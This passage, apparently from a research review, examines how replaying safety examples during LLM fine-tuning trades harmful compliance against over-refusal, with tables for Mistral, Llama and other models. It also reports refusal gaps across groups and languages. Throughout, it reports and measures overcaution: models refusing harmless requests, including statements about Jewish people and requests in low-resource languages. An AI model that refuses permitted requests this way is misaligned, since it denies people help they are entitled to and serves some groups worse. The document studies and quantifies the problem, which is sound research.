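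*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal representations of harmful prompts, ordinary prompts, and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The last group often lay near the boundary between the other two. Training that moves this boundary so that a model refuses more harmful requests is therefore likely to make it refuse some of these harmless ones too.

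### Two ways to replay the same examples

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured both kinds of error. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on writing code, then on summarising German texts, and then on answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and the replay runs added the same 500 safety examples to every task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful prompt with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking prompt with a helpful answer.

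The researchers kept only prompts that the base model already handled correctly, which is one of mix-cd's two conditions for collateral damage. They didn't apply the other condition, which is that the model later forgets the example, and they used a fixed mixture throughout, so their replay wasn't aimed at the most-damaged data.

Their loss has three parts:

total loss = task loss + b · supervised loss + a · matching loss

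The supervised loss is the ordinary loss on the stored refusals and answers. The matching loss is the average squared difference between the training model's and the base model's scores for each possible next token. Setting a and b to 0 or 1 gives four versions: no replay, supervised replay, output matching, or both.

Supervised replay and output matching have different effects even on the same prompt. Suppose the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.6. Supervised replay keeps pushing that probability towards 1, which can make the model more cautious than the base model. Output matching penalises any change from the base model's scores, whether it makes the model more or less cautious.

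The table gives percentages averaged over three task orders. Harmful compliance is the share of 240 harmful requests that the model carried out. Over-refusal is the share of 500 harmless requests that it refused. The harmless requests came from a set chosen to be difficult.

| | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
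| Base model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Output matching | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

On Mistral, supervised replay cut harmful compliance to 51.1 points below the base model's level but raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Output matching had much smaller effects, cutting harmful compliance by 5.4 points and raising over-refusal by 5.1. Supervised replay raised Mistral's over-refusal less on XSTest, an easier set of 250 harmless prompts, from 4.8% to 28.0%.

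For Llama, the measured effect of supervised replay depends heavily on the baseline. Replay raised over-refusal by only 4.8 points over the base model, which already refused most of the difficult prompts. The rise was 66 points over fine-tuning without replay, because fine-tuning had removed most of the base model's excessive caution and replay restored it.

None of this showed up in the scores on the new tasks. Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four versions, up from 9.8 before fine-tuning. An engineer who checked only task scores and compliance with harmful requests would have judged supervised replay a clear success.

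The shift can also occur without replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the parameter changes after fine-tuning and replays no data. On Llama, it cut harmful compliance from 38.3% to 20.3% and raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%.

Not every model has to answer more harmful requests in order to refuse fewer harmless ones. Across 21 open models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two error rates, and one Qwen model kept both below 1% on a broader set of prompts. *PowerBench* (2026), by contrast, cites earlier benchmarks in which models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. Some models evidently separate the two kinds of request better than others, but training a given model on replayed refusals may still make it refuse more of both.

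### How damage-led replay might divide the same budget

The best evidence that concentrating replay moves the error comes from changing the mixture. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated two of the Mistral runs that used both signals, with the same replay budget but with 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

| | 350 harmful, 150 harmless | 250 of each |
|---|---|---|
| First task order: harmful compliance | 8.3% | 13.8% |
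| First task order: over-refusal | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| Second task order: harmful compliance | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| Second task order: over-refusal | 64.6% | 50.0% |

Shifting 100 examples from refusals to helpful answers lowered over-refusal by 11 to 15 points and raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points. On XSTest, however, over-refusal fell by less than 2 points. These results suggest that the makeup of the replay data affects whether the model errs by refusing harmless requests or by complying with harmful ones, but two runs of one model can't establish the best mixture.

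A damage-led scheme would probably make the mixture more lopsided at first. When the researchers fine-tuned Mistral without replay, harmful compliance rose by 17.5 points and over-refusal fell by 9.1 points. If the scheme had one bin for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones, most of the damage would be in the harmful bin, so refusals would get a larger share of the replay.

Unlike a fixed mixture, however, the scheme should shift replay toward harmless prompts as over-refusal grows, because a harmless prompt that the base model answered and the new model refuses counts as damaged. By the end of supervised replay on Mistral, at most 1% of the harmful test prompts were damaged, compared with at least 53% of the difficult harmless ones. If the old data had the original 70:30 mixture and similar damage rates, mix-cd's rule would then give harmless prompts about 96% of the replay.

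The correction would work only if the old data contained harmless prompts that look harmful. If the data contained only refusals, the scheme could not detect over-refusal. It could also miss the damage if the harmless prompts shared a bin with thousands of ordinary questions, or if there were so few that the model memorised the answers.

Even with good data, the scheme would leave Llama's existing over-refusal alone, because the base model's own refusals can't count as damage.

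### What variety among harm categories protects

Engineers can also select safety examples by what the response does and by the category of harm, a method that *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* calls behaviour-aware sampling. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 20,000 general instructions and 50 to 1,000 examples from a public safety collection. Like those Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, these safety examples stood in for the model's original safety training.

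The researchers first added 50 examples of one kind at a time: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, or answers to harmless requests. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful output most. The researchers then had a language model label the safety examples by harm category and drew equally from each category, in one version using all the safety examples and in another using only refusals of harmful requests.

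The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers to 700 harmful prompts, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). Without safety examples, the score was 2.37.

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Equal draws per category | Equal draws, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
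| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Careful selection helped most with 100 or 150 examples and made little difference with 500. With 100 examples, nearly all the improvement came from drawing only refusals. With 150, variety and the restriction to refusals contributed about equally. On a separate test with 150 examples, attacks succeeded 27.4% of the time with random choice, 23.4% with equal draws and 20.4% with equal draws of refusals.

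The paper's headline result, a 41% cut in harmfulness, comes from a related method that chose 100 refusals by their similarity to known examples of each category. Those refusals make up 0.5% of the fine-tuning data. The abstract's figure of 0.05% appears to be an error.

Drawing equally from each category protects categories that are rare or seem undamaged. Suppose 1% of a safety collection concerns privacy, and fine-tuning has damaged 5% of those examples compared with 10% overall. A uniform draw of 150 examples would include one or two about privacy on average, with a 22% chance of none. A damage-led draw would average less than one, with a 47% chance of none. With 14 categories, an equal draw would guarantee at least ten privacy examples. This guarantee matters most when the damage estimate is wrong, or when the next round of fine-tuning damages a category that was undamaged in the last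 round.

Drawing equally from each harm category could still leave out some groups of people. All ten or so examples in a hate-speech category could concern the same religion, for instance. Equal draws also ignore differences in damage between categories, so engineers might use them only to set a minimum for each category, as they could for small bins under mix-cd.

Drawing only refusals for replay leaves out examples of harmless requests that the model should answer, however varied the refusals are. In these experiments too, over-refusal rose as the number of safety examples grew, while harmfulness fell more and more slowly.

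### Who bears the refusals

Recent studies have found that models refuse harmless statements about some groups more often than others. Al Hasan and Biswas tested models on about 125,000 harmless statements from ToxiGen, the collection of statements about 13 groups that Ung and colleagues used to study forgetting. Llama-3.1-8B refused to engage with 8.6% of them overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. In one example, the older Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who said they were proud to be Jewish.

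Each group has thousands of statements, so chance can't explain gaps this large. Labelling errors might explain part of them, because ToxiGen's statements are machine-written and some of those labelled harmless may be hostile. Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well from abuse, but their figures clearly support this for only one model, Airavata.

Refusal rates can change when a user claims an identity, as well as when a prompt mentions one. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be a Black man instead of a white man. Claiming to be Singaporean lowered the rate by 1.8 points. The other model, from the Qwen family, refused nothing.

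Most of Gemma's refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Only 38 of 1,743 were outright refusals on policy grounds, so the result is better evidence of unequal service than of over-refusal caused by safety training.

Haq and Saldías also found that requests phrased in African American English drew 116 evasions out of 2,219 prompts, compared with 630 out of 2,219 when the user said he was Black. Plain requests in standard English, with no mention of identity, drew 95. The dialect itself therefore seems to have made little difference. However, the researchers used a single invented sentence to represent the dialect, so real speakers might fare differently.

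The evidence on languages points to a double disadvantage. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* compares refusals in ten languages that each make up more than 1% of Common Crawl with refusals in six that each make up less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The table gives the percentage of requests refused.

| | Harmful, common languages | Harmful, rare languages | Harmless, common languages | Harmless, rare languages |
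|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 28.8 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 32.5 | 0.6 | 5.9 |

All three models refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones in the rare languages. Yoruba accounts for part of the higher refusal rate on harmless requests. Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless requests in Yoruba, and leaving that language out lowers the average for rare languages from 9.9% to 6.5%. The automated judge also overcounted refusals. People checked 600 answers in these languages and disagreed with 32 of the 146 that the judge had labeled as refusals.

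The harmless requests were ordinary instructions, so the model may have refused some of them because it didn't understand them. Replaying more refusals in these languages could reduce harmful answers, but it might also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

Other studies confirm that the gaps in refusal between languages vary. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 harmful requests in English but only 7 of them in Somali, while Gemma-2-9B refused 60 in Somali. *PowerBench*, which tests requests that would shift power, found that 22 models refused about as often in Chinese as on average across eight languages.

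These studies tested existing models and did not compare versions before and after replay. They show which groups over-refusal affects now, but any further refusals caused by replay could affect different groups.

Replay could harm the group it is meant to protect. Jewish people were among the groups about which Ung and colleagues' model forgot most, and Llama-3.1-8B is especially prone to refuse harmless statements about them. Replay aimed at the most-damaged data might therefore include more hateful statements about Jewish people, each paired with a refusal. This could make the model even more reluctant to discuss Jewish life. Engineers could reduce this risk by adding a harmless example about the same group for each hateful one.

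### What a team would have to measure

Before relying on prioritised replay, a team would need to measure both errors in the same slices of data.

| | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| By harm category | Harmful requests in each category | Harmless requests that resemble them |
| By group | Abusive requests aimed at each group | Harmless requests that mention the group, come from users who say they belong to it, or use its dialect |
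| By language | The same harmful requests in each language, including languages absent from the new data | Both ordinary and suspicious-looking harmless requests in each language |

The main comparison is again with uniform replay on the same budget. A third run without replay would show the effect of fine-tuning alone, which matters for a model like Llama, whose base version is already too cautious.

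Parts of this programme already exist. Cohere's report on its model *Command A* (2025) gives safety scores for the same prompts in nine languages, and describes over-refusal prompts that human annotators adapted for each language. Pan and colleagues built an over-refusal test with 100 prompts for each combination of seven languages and 12 harm categories. But all seven languages are widely used online, so the test doesn't cover the speakers most likely to face both errors.

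Categories and languages may also interact. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards were slightly weaker in languages other than English, and that the gap varied by type of harm.

A team needs about 290 prompts per run to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in over-refusal from 20% to 30%, or usually fewer if both runs use the same prompts. Ten harm categories, ten groups and five languages make 25 slices, and testing each for both errors would take about 14,500 prompts. Testing every combination of category, group and language would take 290,000, so a team would have to choose the combinations that worry it most. Even the 25 slices involve 50 comparisons, of which two or three would probably look significant by chance, so the team should repeat any significant comparisons with new prompts and another training run.

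The scoring needs checking too. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge the same answers, the judges gave Llama-3.1-8B similar over-refusal rates (8.6% and 8.7%) but different harmful-compliance rates (0.1% and 1.1%). Counting refusals can also miss differences in how a model refuses. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the length of refusals, and whether they were full or partial, varied with the group that a toxic prompt targeted.

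Examining the model's internals cannot replace these tests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the internal direction that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, which other researchers have linked to refusal. On Mistral, output matching kept this direction almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.98 to the base model's, compared with 0.72 under supervised replay. Yet the model trained with output matching carried out 47% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for the one trained with supervised replay.
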